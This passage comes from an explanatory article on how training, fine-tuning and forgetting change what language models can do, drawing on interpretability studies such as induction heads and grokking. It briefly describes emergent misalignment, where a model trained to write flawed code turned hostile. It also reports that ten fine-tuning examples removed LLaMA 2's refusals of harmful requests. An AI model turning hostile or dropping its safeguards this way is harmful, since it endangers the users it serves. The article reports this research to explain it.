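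Other recent work supports the more sceptical view. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without an outside source of new solutions, this training mainly changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, eight attempts will all fail 85% of the time, so training usually has no right answer to reinforce. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, reporting that the training changed the models' final output probabilities but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

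*What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do, but its evidence is one run with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The score rose by 2.1 points when the model had one attempt at each problem and fell from 0.667 to 0.633 when it had 64. The 64-attempt scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem.

Reinforcement learning seems mostly to make models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally, while adding some new abilities near the limit of what they could do before. All the detailed evidence comes from fairly small open models. Outsiders can't compare the largest commercial models before and after reinforcement learning because the developers don't release the base models.

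### A change in what a model tends to do

Training can also change what a model tends to do without giving it a new skill. In "emergent misalignment", fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions. The model could almost certainly have written such answers before if a user had asked it to play a villain, so emergent misalignment is not an emergent ability in the sense used here.

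A disposition can disappear just as quickly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Meta's LLaMA 2 on ten examples that recast it as a completely obedient assistant. Its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to zero. They then trained it on ten other harmful requests, each paired with a refusal the original model had written, and the rate rose back to about 99%.

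Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier safety training had survived. But training on ten refusals might teach any chat model to refuse, even one that never had safety training. Without such a model for comparison, we can't tell whether the ten refusals restored the effect of the earlier training or taught the model to refuse from scratch.

### Prompts that restore a lost ability

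Finding a prompt that brings an ability back is the easiest way to show that it was only hidden. Fine-tuning can change which task a model infers from a prompt. For instance, a model fine-tuned only to sort reviews into good and bad might label every text that way, even one the user wants summarised. A clearer prompt could then recover the summary. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Kotha and colleagues in which a different prompt restored lost capabilities.

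In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues restored performance on earlier tasks either by giving the model part of a correct line of reasoning or by adding a meaningless string of text to the original instructions.

If a meaningless string restores a fine-tuned model's right answers, the weights must still have contained what was needed to produce them, because the string can't supply missing knowledge. Restoring the answers with part of a correct solution is much weaker evidence. That hint may give away most of the answer, so it could also help a model that had never learned the task. To rule this out, researchers would have to give the same hint to such a model and compare the scores.

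### Retraining on some facts and testing others

When no prompt brings out the ability, researchers can train the model briefly on the old task and see how much of it returns. But this training may teach the ability again, so they need some way to tell whether the model still had it or relearned it.

Zheng and colleagues solved this problem with invented facts. They trained a model on short texts about 100,000 people who don't exist, giving each one a birthday, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and the employer's city. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

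The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday gives no information about anyone else's, so this retraining could teach the model how to answer but not the answers to the test questions. A model that had never learned the facts would have scored close to zero.

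Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and copies from the end of training to 96%. The fall to 10% was therefore almost entirely a loss of access to the ability. If anything, these figures understate the recovery, because the 10% score checked only the first token of each answer, while the recovered scores required the whole answer to be right.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They prevented some of it by freezing the model's lower layers while it learned the new facts. With freezing, accuracy on the old task after training was 44% instead of 11%, while the other methods they tried that don't use stored old data reached at most 22%. Replaying some of the old questions during the new training also restored performance.

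Retraining a model on half of what it seems to have forgotten and testing it on the other half works for facts, which are independent of each other, but not for skills. If a model seems to have forgotten addition and is retrained on half of all two-digit sums, it may learn a general method and get the other half right, whether or not it remembered anything. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare it with a second model that was as similar as possible but had never learned to add. If the first model needed 100 examples to reach 90% accuracy and the second needed 10,000, the first had almost certainly retained something useful. This comparison is rarely available for large language models, because it would require training a second one without arithmetic.

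### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then trained it only on new biographies whose answers overlapped with those in B. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined again. The new training data didn't include A, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse.

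They explain this with a small model of memory. For each question, it gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest. Suppose that for a fact from set A, the right answer scores 5, the best wrong answer in A's part of the vocabulary scores 2, and the best answer in B's part scores 3. All the new facts have answers in B's part, so the first effect of training on them is to raise every score in that part. If training adds 4, the best B answer scores 7 and beats the right answer. But the right answer still beats every other answer in A's part, and subtracting the 4 would put it back on top.

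This shift affects old facts because their inputs have features in common with the new ones. In the memory model, the internal states of the old facts all move in the same direction at about this rate:

rate of change = −α × (average error on the new facts)

Here α measures how much the inputs have in common. If they have nothing in common, α is zero and the collapse disappears.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard operation in transformers that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, the part that identifies a particular fact becomes a smaller share of that length. If that part has length 1 and the shift has length 3, its share is 1/√10, or about 32%. Early in training, this reduction helps with the new facts because their identifying parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned those facts, the reduction hinders their recall,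 so training shrinks the shift and the facts in A become readable again.

Inspecting the memory model confirmed that the facts in A had been there all along. At the lowest point of the collapse, the model still ranked the right answer first within A's part of the vocabulary for most of these facts. In the transformer, subtracting the shift common to every fact eliminated the collapse. A single shift can't contain thousands of separate birthdays and employers, so the weights must still have held them.

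Some of the forgetting also came from gradual damage to the old facts. Each new fact slightly disturbed the old facts whose inputs most resembled its own, and these disturbances accumulated and caused the slow decline at the end. When the new answers overlapped with both A and B, the model steadily lost facts from both sets, with no collapse or recovery. New learning can therefore hide old facts or gradually damage them in the same model, depending on what is learned.

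### Repairs that use the original weights

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, restored abilities that models had lost in fine-tuning, without further training. For each weight matrix, their method takes the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, ranks the directions of change by strength, keeps the few strongest and undoes the rest. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.9 times the median strength. In one layer they examined, 30 of 3,072 directions passed the cutoff.

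They reason that fine-tuning makes a few large, coordinated changes that improve performance on the new task, and many small, nearly random ones. The small changes don't help with the new task, but they can damage old abilities.

The most dramatic case was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that they fine-tuned on medical exam questions:

| Version of the model | Medical questions | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
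|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1% | 93.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 75.3% | 1.1% |
| After the repair | 75.5% | 81.6% |
| Plain average of original and fine-tuned weights | 75.4% | 85.9% |

The repair recovered most of the mathematics without reducing the medical gain. In this case a plain average of the old and new weights did even better, although Harmon and colleagues had found averaging unreliable. Across 14 fine-tuned models, the new method recovered about 81% of the lost points on average, compared with 76% for averaging. It also kept 73% of the incidental improvements from fine-tuning on other tests, while averaging kept 56%. The models had 3 or 4 billion parameters, and each result comes from a single training run.

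This is a useful remedy, but it doesn't show that the mathematical ability had survived in the fine-tuned weights. The repair put back most of the original model, so it could have restored the ability even if fine-tuning had erased it. Palit and colleagues' subtraction is better evidence of survival because it changed so little. Abro and Tahir did show that the medical improvement didn't require most of the changes that had damaged the mathematical ability.

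A fall from 93% to 1.1% after training on medical questions looks more like a change in how the model answers than the loss of all its arithmetic knowledge. The model may, for example, have stopped working through problems or giving a number at the end. Similar format failures can be mistaken for forgetting in released models. Testing the fine-tuned weights with different prompts, or after brief retraining, would help settle this.

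### Why failed recovery doesn't prove erasure

Researchers can prove that an ability survived by recovering it, but failing to recover it doesn't prove that it is gone. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Retraining may use too few examples or the wrong learning rate, and it can overwrite the ability. Inspecting the network can also miss an ability, since the information may be in a layer or a form that nobody has checked. Even if the circuit for an ability is intact, other parts of the network may no longer use it.

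Erasure is possible, though, and the two-weight model from the beginning shows what proving it would require. Training on task A gave the weights (1, 0), and training on task B then moved them to (0.5, −0.5). Suppose the model had instead started task B with the weights (2, 1), which give 2 on task A instead of 1. Its output on B would then be 3, and training would lower both weights by 1.5 to bring that output to zero. The weights would again end at (0.5, −0.5), so no one can determine from them whether the earlier answer on task A was 1 or 2.

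Two different training histories would almost never give a network with billions of weights exactly the same values. Some trace of a lost ability therefore probably remains in most cases, even if no practical method can use it. "Erased" is best taken to mean that recovering the ability takes about as much data and training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

Researchers have the same difficulty showing that an ability is new, since they can report only that the prompts, attempts and light training they tried on the earlier model didn't bring it out. Sol's score of 13.3% on the public ARC games looked like a limit of the model until OpenAI changed two settings.

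## Inside the network when an ability appears

Behavioural tests often can't show whether an ability is new, but researchers can sometimes look in the model's weights for the circuit that produces it. A circuit is a small set of network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. If a circuit is missing from one checkpoint and present in a later one, it formed during the training between them. In a few cases, researchers have worked out what a circuit computes and followed it as it formed.

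### Copying from earlier in the text

GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced at least part of this ability, in Anthropic's own models, to attention heads that work in pairs. Suppose a text has already mentioned "the Dursleys", which the model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and has now got as far as a second "D" and "urs". The pair works like this:

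1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds to every token a record of the token before it. The first "leys" therefore carries the information that it came after "urs".
2. An induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, "urs", with all these records. It finds the match at the first "leys" and draws its information from there.
3. The induction head then raises the probability that the next token is "leys".

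This mechanism works for any token, including random ones the model has never seen side by side, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases. It normally requires at least two layers, because the induction head uses the output of the previous-token head in an earlier layer.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure learning from the prompt, they compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. A model that makes good use of earlier text should predict the later token better. The difference stayed below 0.15 until the models had seen about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it remained for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models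 was 1 or 2% of the way through training. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

The new circuit also made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the change, the model predicted another "Dursley" and gave "Potter" a lower probability than before.

Induction heads and learning from the prompt may appear together because they share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer to test the link. They let each head mix the information it uses to match a token with the same information from the previous token. This does the previous-token head's job, so even a one-layer model can form an induction head. With this change, one-layer models learned to use the prompt, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than usual. The researchers also switched off individual heads in trained models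 and found that, in small models made only of attention layers, almost all the learning from the prompt came from induction heads.

The evidence is weaker for large models. The researchers didn't switch off heads in their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints for each of the large ones. They did find heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copy random sequences and also do something more abstract, including one that matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. But they acknowledge that large models may form other circuits during the same period of training, for instance because this is when a model first learns to combine heads from different layers. Induction heads surely contribute to learning from the prompt in large models, but this study doesn't establish whether they account for most of it.

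A smaller experiment shows that a network can change its method during training. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a two-layer transformer suddenly reached 99.99% accuracy on a task of this kind when induction heads formed in its second layer. After that, blocking the first layer's direct effect on the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Doing the same at earlier checkpoints lowered accuracy more, so the network had begun with a cruder method that used only the first layer.

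### How a network learned to add on a circle

Grokking offers a more complete view because the network is small enough to analyse in full. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 from any total above 112, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network was trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right and nearly all the others wrong. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the same examples.

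The finished network turns addition into rotation. On an ordinary clock face, 8 o'clock is at 240 degrees and 7 o'clock at 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. The network does the same on a circle with 113 positions. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry, such as

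cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its largest value, 1, when c is the right answer.

With only one frequency, the right answer would barely outscore the closest wrong one, 1 to 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

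This account fits the network very well. Five waves of this form explain 95% of the variation in its outputs. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the outputs, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else, performance improved slightly.

Because the researchers knew which five frequencies the circuit used, they could measure how much of it was already present at earlier checkpoints. One measure is the loss when they keep only those frequencies, which falls as the circuit improves. The other is the loss on the training examples when they remove those frequencies. Memorised answers don't depend on any particular frequency, so this loss rises only when the network begins to rely on the circuit.

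| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Level | Drops suddenly |

The circuit therefore grew for thousands of passes without raising the test score. The score jumped only when the network lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit's answers to unseen sums.

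Nanda and colleagues attribute the loss of the memorised answers to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Once the circuit could solve the training examples by itself, the memorised answers were redundant, and removing them allowed smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked. With enough training examples, they learned the seen and unseen sums at the same time.

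This is the best existing case of gradual progress behind a sudden gain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of networks, says researchers have demonstrated measures of such progress most completely in grokking. A serious limitation is that Nanda and colleagues could compute these measures only after finding the five frequencies in the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

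Understanding the finished circuit also doesn't explain why training produced that circuit rather than another. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) discusses two known algorithms for this task, nicknamed Clock and Pizza, and describes the training that leads to them as much less well understood than the algorithms.

### Grokking is a special case

Grokking is a kind of abrupt learning in the broad sense used here. Baherwani and colleagues use "abrupt learning" more narrowly, to mean a sudden fall in the training loss. Their definition excludes grokking, where the training loss has already fallen before the late improvement.

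A network that groks trains on a few thousand examples thousands of times, so it can memorise them. A language model in pretraining trains on most of its text only once or a few times and can't memorise much of it. When it suddenly gets better at something, its training loss on the relevant tokens usually falls too, as it did when induction heads formed. Grokking shows that a circuit can grow while the test score stays flat, but that doesn't mean memorised answers hide this growth in a language model.

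### The same skill at different times

Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The larger models generally learned to continue a repeated sequence earlier in training. The researchers determined when each model learned to do this using the 154 checkpoints that Pythia's developers had published from each run.

They found much the same with three other skills. Two were completing a word that had already appeared in the text, which induction heads do, and supplying the next number in a numbered list. The third was working out who receives something. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Many of the models with around 100 million parameters never learned this third skill.

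For each skill, the researchers gave the models a single example and looked for the first checkpoint at which the right token was the most probable. That is an all-or-nothing test, but they also plotted the probability of the right token, which can rise gradually. That probability stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to all-or-nothing metrics doesn't explain the jumps.

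Most of the checkpoints, though, are 1,000 training steps apart, and a Pythia model reads about 2 billion tokens in that interval. The entire change that Olsson and colleagues observed took about 2.5 billion tokens, so a rise that looks vertical on these graphs could still have been fairly gradual from step to step.

### Moving attention from one checkpoint to another

The most important experiment in the study tested whether changes in attention cause the jump. Besides computing how much to draw from each earlier token, an attention head computes what information to take from it. The head's output is the weighted sum:

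output = s1·v1 + s2·v2 + s3·v3 + ...

Here s1, s2 and so on are the attention weights, and v1, v2 and so on are the information from each token.

Baherwani and colleagues ran the same example through the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. They then replaced one head's attention weights in the earlier checkpoint with those from the later one, leaving everything else unchanged, a technique called patching. After patching each head separately, they ranked the heads by how much each patch raised the probability of the right token, then patched up to 16 of the top heads together.

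Patching the top heads recovered most of the gain, and patching more heads recovered more. In the repeated-sequence task, two of the heads had clear roles. One drew on the previous token and the other on the token to copy, much like the two heads in an induction circuit. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head drew heavily on "John" before the jump and mostly on "Mary" after it.

This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything else it needed. The patch changed only where the heads drew their information from. It added no new information about words or names, and the rest of the network could already turn what the heads passed on into the right answer. The ability was almost there, but no prompt would have brought it out. Whether to call it hidden or absent at that checkpoint, in the last section's terms, depends partly on how those words are defined.

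The result is narrow. The test used the last checkpoint before the jump, so it didn't measure how much was missing at earlier checkpoints. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same example they used to measure the recovery. Each of the largest models had roughly 120 to 270 heads to choose from, so some of the top 16 may have raised the probability of that word by chance, without doing anything useful on other examples.

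A stricter test would choose the heads on one set of examples and patch them on another. Baherwani and colleagues checked whether different examples of the repetition task led to the same heads. In the seven 410-million-parameter models that could do every example, two examples shared about 6 of their top 16 heads on average, compared with one or two expected by chance. The overlap was 10 heads in one model and only 2 in another. The method therefore seems to find some heads that most of the models use across examples, along with many that are specific to one example.

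All of these skills are simple, and the researchers leave open whether the results apply to more complex abilities or to models with more than a billion parameters.

### Why some patterns are hard to find

If finding the right attention pattern is the obstacle, the difficulty of the pattern should determine how long a model takes to learn. To test this, Baherwani and colleagues designed tasks with a single correct pattern, which ordinary language lacks.

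In one of them, the model reads a row of random bits and must output a new row. Each output bit depends on a fixed selection of the input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. The model isn't told which bits are selected. Finding only some of them doesn't improve its accuracy. If three bits matter and a head has found two, the model's guess is still right only half the time, because the third bit can reverse the answer. This probably explains much of the long plateau in the loss.

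With 16 input bits, three of which mattered for each output bit, the loss fell in a series of jumps. In the jump the researchers examined, two attention heads switched from attending to all the input bits about equally to attending to the ones that mattered for a single output bit. Networks trained from different random seeds learned the output bits in different orders.

The task was hardest when about half the bits mattered. That makes sense if the model is searching among possible subsets of bits, since there are many more ways to choose half the bits than a few or nearly all.

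| Input bits | Bits that matter | Possible selections | Result within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 | Learned |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | Learned, in jumps |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | Almost no progress |
| 32 | 16 | About 600 million | No real progress |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | Learned |

The number of selections can't be the whole explanation, and a longer input seems to make the search harder in itself. There are only 496 ways to choose 2 bits from 32, fewer than the 560 ways to choose 3 from 16, yet the models made little progress with 32 bits unless one bit or all of them mattered.

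The second task shows this more directly. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours, and the model has to work out from the earlier rows which of 256 rule sets applies. The pattern to find is always three adjacent cells in the previous row. But as the researchers lengthened the rows, the plateau got longer and the eventual drop more abrupt. With rows of 512 cells, no model made progress within 10,000 steps.

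The researchers then supplied the missing pattern by adding a bonus to the attention each head gave to the right positions. The plateau nearly disappeared. With 16 bits, eight of which mattered, the model now learned the task in under 1,000 steps. With the rows of cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length. Evidently, the model had spent nearly all of the original plateau learning the pattern, and the rest of the computation was easy to learn.

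These patterns depend only on position, whereas an induction head has to find a different place in every text. Baherwani and colleagues warn that such heads may behave differently. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that length matters for induction heads too. In a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task, the time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the wait.

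The synthetic tasks also suggest why larger models acquire skills earlier. Giving a model more attention heads consistently helped, and Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head has an independent chance of learning the pattern. If that chance were 5% in a given stretch of training, at least one head would learn the pattern 34% of the time in a model with 8 heads and 81% of the time in a model with 32. This would explain why Zhao and colleagues found, across seeds, that the outcome of a single run is partly luck but the odds improve with size.

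This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it in the Pythia models, where heads, layers and everything else grow together. Larger size didn't always help in the synthetic tasks. Adding layers never improved learning of the bit-selection task much, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed at it completely.

### Blocking a circuit while it forms

Patching shows what a nearly finished model lacks. It doesn't show whether a model could have learned the skill some other way. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, investigated this by interfering with training itself. They used BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words. (This is not the Chen who tested GPT-4 on prime numbers.)

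In a trained BERT model, some attention heads specialise in grammar; one may link a verb to its object, and another a noun to its adjective. Chen and colleagues measured how often a word's most relevant head drew on the word's true grammatical partner. In three runs with different seeds, this measure rose sharply at about the same point, between 20,000 and 30,000 steps into training, as the loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both changes were abrupt even on continuous measures.

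To find out whether the grammatical heads were necessary, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatical partners. In other runs, they rewarded it. These are the averages after 100,000 steps:

| Attention between grammatical partners | Loss on missing words | Accuracy on pairs of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
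| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

With the penalty, the sudden improvement in grammar never came. Chen and colleagues conclude that the grammatical heads are necessary for handling complex grammar. Their results support a weaker claim, because a model that scored 67%, where guessing would score 50%, had learned a lot of grammar without those heads. The researchers also accept that models eventually find other ways to represent some of it. The penalty also kept heads from using some of the most informative words in a sentence, which would probably hurt performance whether or not grammar was involved.

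The reward produced more grammatical attention than usual, but it didn't improve accuracy on grammar, and it made the model worse at filling in words. The heads may be needed for the sudden improvement, but having more of them isn't enough to increase it.

The effect of the penalty depended on when the researchers lifted it. Models trained with the penalty had an early jump of their own, at around 6,000 steps, when they apparently learned a different strategy. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before that jump, the grammatical heads still formed, and sooner than usual. If they lifted it well after, the heads never showed their usual sudden rise. Lifting it during the jump produced the worst models. What a network can learn may therefore depend on what it has already learned, which would help explain why runs of the same size can end up with different abilities. However, the experiment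 used only three seeds per condition, and the benefit of a brief penalty faded with longer training.

### Jumps that an average can hide

Other evidence seems to contradict all these jumps. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) looked at tasks on which large models had suddenly done much better than small ones, and found that scores rose smoothly during each training run.

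The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. *Training Trajectories* followed scores on whole tasks, while Baherwani and colleagues followed single examples and found that performance on examples of the same task jumped at different points in training. An average over jumps at different times rises gradually, so smooth task scores are compatible with abrupt learning of individual examples, though they don't prove it.

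Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding such jumps without knowing in advance which skill to look for. It splits up the loss in two ways. First, it follows the loss on each token separately instead of averaging over all of them. Then it divides each change in that loss among different directions of movement in the weights. Ignoring a correction for curvature, the share that belongs to one direction is

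share = (slope of the token's loss in that direction) × (distance the weights moved in that direction)

The researchers chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply. For each direction, they added up each token's shares over training to get a curve, then grouped tokens with similar curves. Tokens that improve together along the same direction may depend on the same skill.

They tested this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of an answer require carrying a 1 from the column before, and the researchers wanted to know whether the method could pick out these digits without being given that information. When they grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, at most about 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. With the new method, the best group reached 97%. More than a third of the new method's groups also had a breakthrough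 after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched grammatical patterns. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose the final labels by reading examples, so these matches are less objective than the result on carrying.

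The breakthroughs found this way may not all be sudden gains in ability. Each curve shows the effect of movement in only one direction. If a token's loss falls steeply along one direction while changes along others offset the drop, the model's actual prediction may improve gradually or not at all. The researchers also discarded every token whose loss rose along the direction they were examining, which was nearly half of the tokens in the addition task. The method is good at finding tokens that share a skill, but the suddenness of the breakthroughs depends partly on how one divides up the loss. A later section discusses the theory that smooth loss curves consist of many such small jumps.

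### How far this reaches towards frontier models

None of these studies explains how an ability arose in a frontier model. The detailed accounts come from networks that add numbers or continue simple patterns. The largest model whose circuits any of them examined is Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, where the evidence is mostly that induction heads and learning from the prompt appeared together.

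Outside researchers can't follow a circuit as it forms in the largest commercial models, because they would need checkpoints from throughout training and the developers don't publish even the final weights. The developers could do this work, but they would also need a precise idea of what to look for. It took Nanda and colleagues a great deal of manual effort to work out how one layer does one kind of sum, and their measures apply only to that task.

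An ability such as writing exploits would be far harder to trace. It probably depends on many circuits, most of which the model also uses for ordinary programming, and it involves generating thousands of tokens instead of one. Anthropic could test successive checkpoints of a model like Mythos Preview to find when it first broke into a program. Researchers would still have to identify the circuits behind the ability and show, by patching or blocking them, that they produce it.

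## Inside the network when an ability is lost

Fewer studies have looked inside networks as they lose abilities than as they gain them. Some measure what changed in a network while its performance fell, which shows only that the two changes happened together. Others give much better evidence of what caused the loss, because they restore old weights, delete neurons or swap layers between checkpoints, then test whether the lost performance returns.

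### The later layers of image classifiers

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers of three standard designs to recognise five categories, such as aeroplanes and cats, and then five others, such as dogs and ships. Each task had its own output layer, but the two tasks shared all the earlier layers. As expected, training on the second task made the networks worse at the first.

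The researchers compared each layer's responses to the same images before and after training on the second task. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and stays high if images that produced similar responses in a layer before still do, even if individual neurons have swapped roles. Layers near the input hardly changed, while those near the output changed a lot.

That result is only a correlation, so they also reset some of the layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest few shared layers raised accuracy on that task considerably, while resetting the lowest layers helped much less. The restored upper layers took their input from the retrained lower layers, so the lower layers must still have supplied most of what the first task needed.

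Replay and a penalty on changing the weights that mattered most to the old task both reduced forgetting, and both kept the upper layers more stable. But stable upper layers aren't strictly necessary to prevent forgetting. The researchers describe a network whose upper layers can change by any amount without causing forgetting, much as changing w2 in the two-weight model has no effect on task A.

### Tasks that are partly alike

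The same study found that, puzzlingly, a new task similar to the old one can cause either less forgetting or more than a dissimilar one. A network that had learned to tell two kinds of object apart forgot less when its next task was also about objects than when it was about animals. But a network that had first learned two animals and two objects together forgot more about the objects when its next task was about objects.

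To explain this, the researchers used a simplified network in which only the last layer changes during the second task. In outline, each training step changes the output for an old image by

−η × sum over the new images of (error on the new image × overlap with the old image)

This is the rule from the two-weight model, except that the overlap is now between the features the lower layers compute rather than the raw inputs. The damage is greatest when the features overlap partially. If the tasks are nearly identical, there is little error to correct, and if their features don't overlap at all, correcting even a large error doesn't change the old outputs.

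The two-weight model shows the same thing. Suppose training on task A has given the weights (1, 0), and a new task has the input (0, 1) and the target −1. We can blend the two tasks in different proportions and train the model on each blend:

| Share of the new task | Input | Target | Error before training | Overlap with A | Output on A afterwards (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
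| 25% | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | (0.25, 0.75) | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 100% | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ramasesh and colleagues blended real pictures and their labels from a first task with those from a second, in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

This also explains the puzzle. A network trained only on objects hasn't learned to represent animals differently, so its features for the two still overlap. A network that has learned to tell animals from objects uses different features for each, so training it on objects mostly affects other objects. Adding a third category of assorted images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar pictures differently, reduced forgetting. A developer therefore can't judge how much two tasks will interfere from the data alone.

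### A wrapper around an old skill

In language models, an ability can seem to disappear while most of its mechanism stays in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples used the letter a and 0.1% used b. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b. The fine-tuning strings often had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer on those strings by counting the a's and adding one.

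The model's accuracy at counting a's quickly collapsed. Jain and colleagues suspected that it was still counting a's internally but had learned a small extra step that changed the answer. They call such a step a wrapper.

To test this, they searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve the model's ability to count a's, and deleted them. In models that had been gently fine-tuned, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old skill and made the model worse at the new task. Removing so few neurons could hardly have taught a model to count, so the counting mechanism must have survived fine-tuning.

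They also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal state. After gentle fine-tuning, a probe could usually recover the number of a's about as well as from the original model. The test strings no longer had one more b than a, so the number of a's could not be inferred from the number of b's. Probing is weaker evidence than pruning, though, because a model may contain information that it no longer uses.

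Finally, the researchers retrained the model to count a. It needed about 3,000 steps to become perfect again, a fairly modest saving over the 4,500 needed by a model that had originally learned to count b instead. When the original training had included more practice on b, the old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps.

The wrapper finding applies mainly to gentle fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues used learning rates that were a hundredth or a tenth of the pretraining average. At the higher rate, the probes became less accurate for the model that had been trained almost entirely on *a*, which suggests that fine-tuning had begun to damage the count itself.

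The researchers repeated the tests on models that write short children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop producing plot twists. After one kind of fine-tuning, 12% of the stories had a twist, the same as for a comparison model that had never trained on twists. After 300 steps of retraining, the figure was 69% and 81% for two fine-tuned models and 44% for the comparison model. Almost all these percentages are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. The loss, which measures prediction error, is better evidence. During retraining, the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

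### A circuit that fine-tuning strengthened

Fine-tuning can also improve an old skill. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced one such improvement to a circuit the model already had. They gave Meta's Llama-7B descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what one of the boxes contained. The original model was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on unrelated arithmetic scored 82%.

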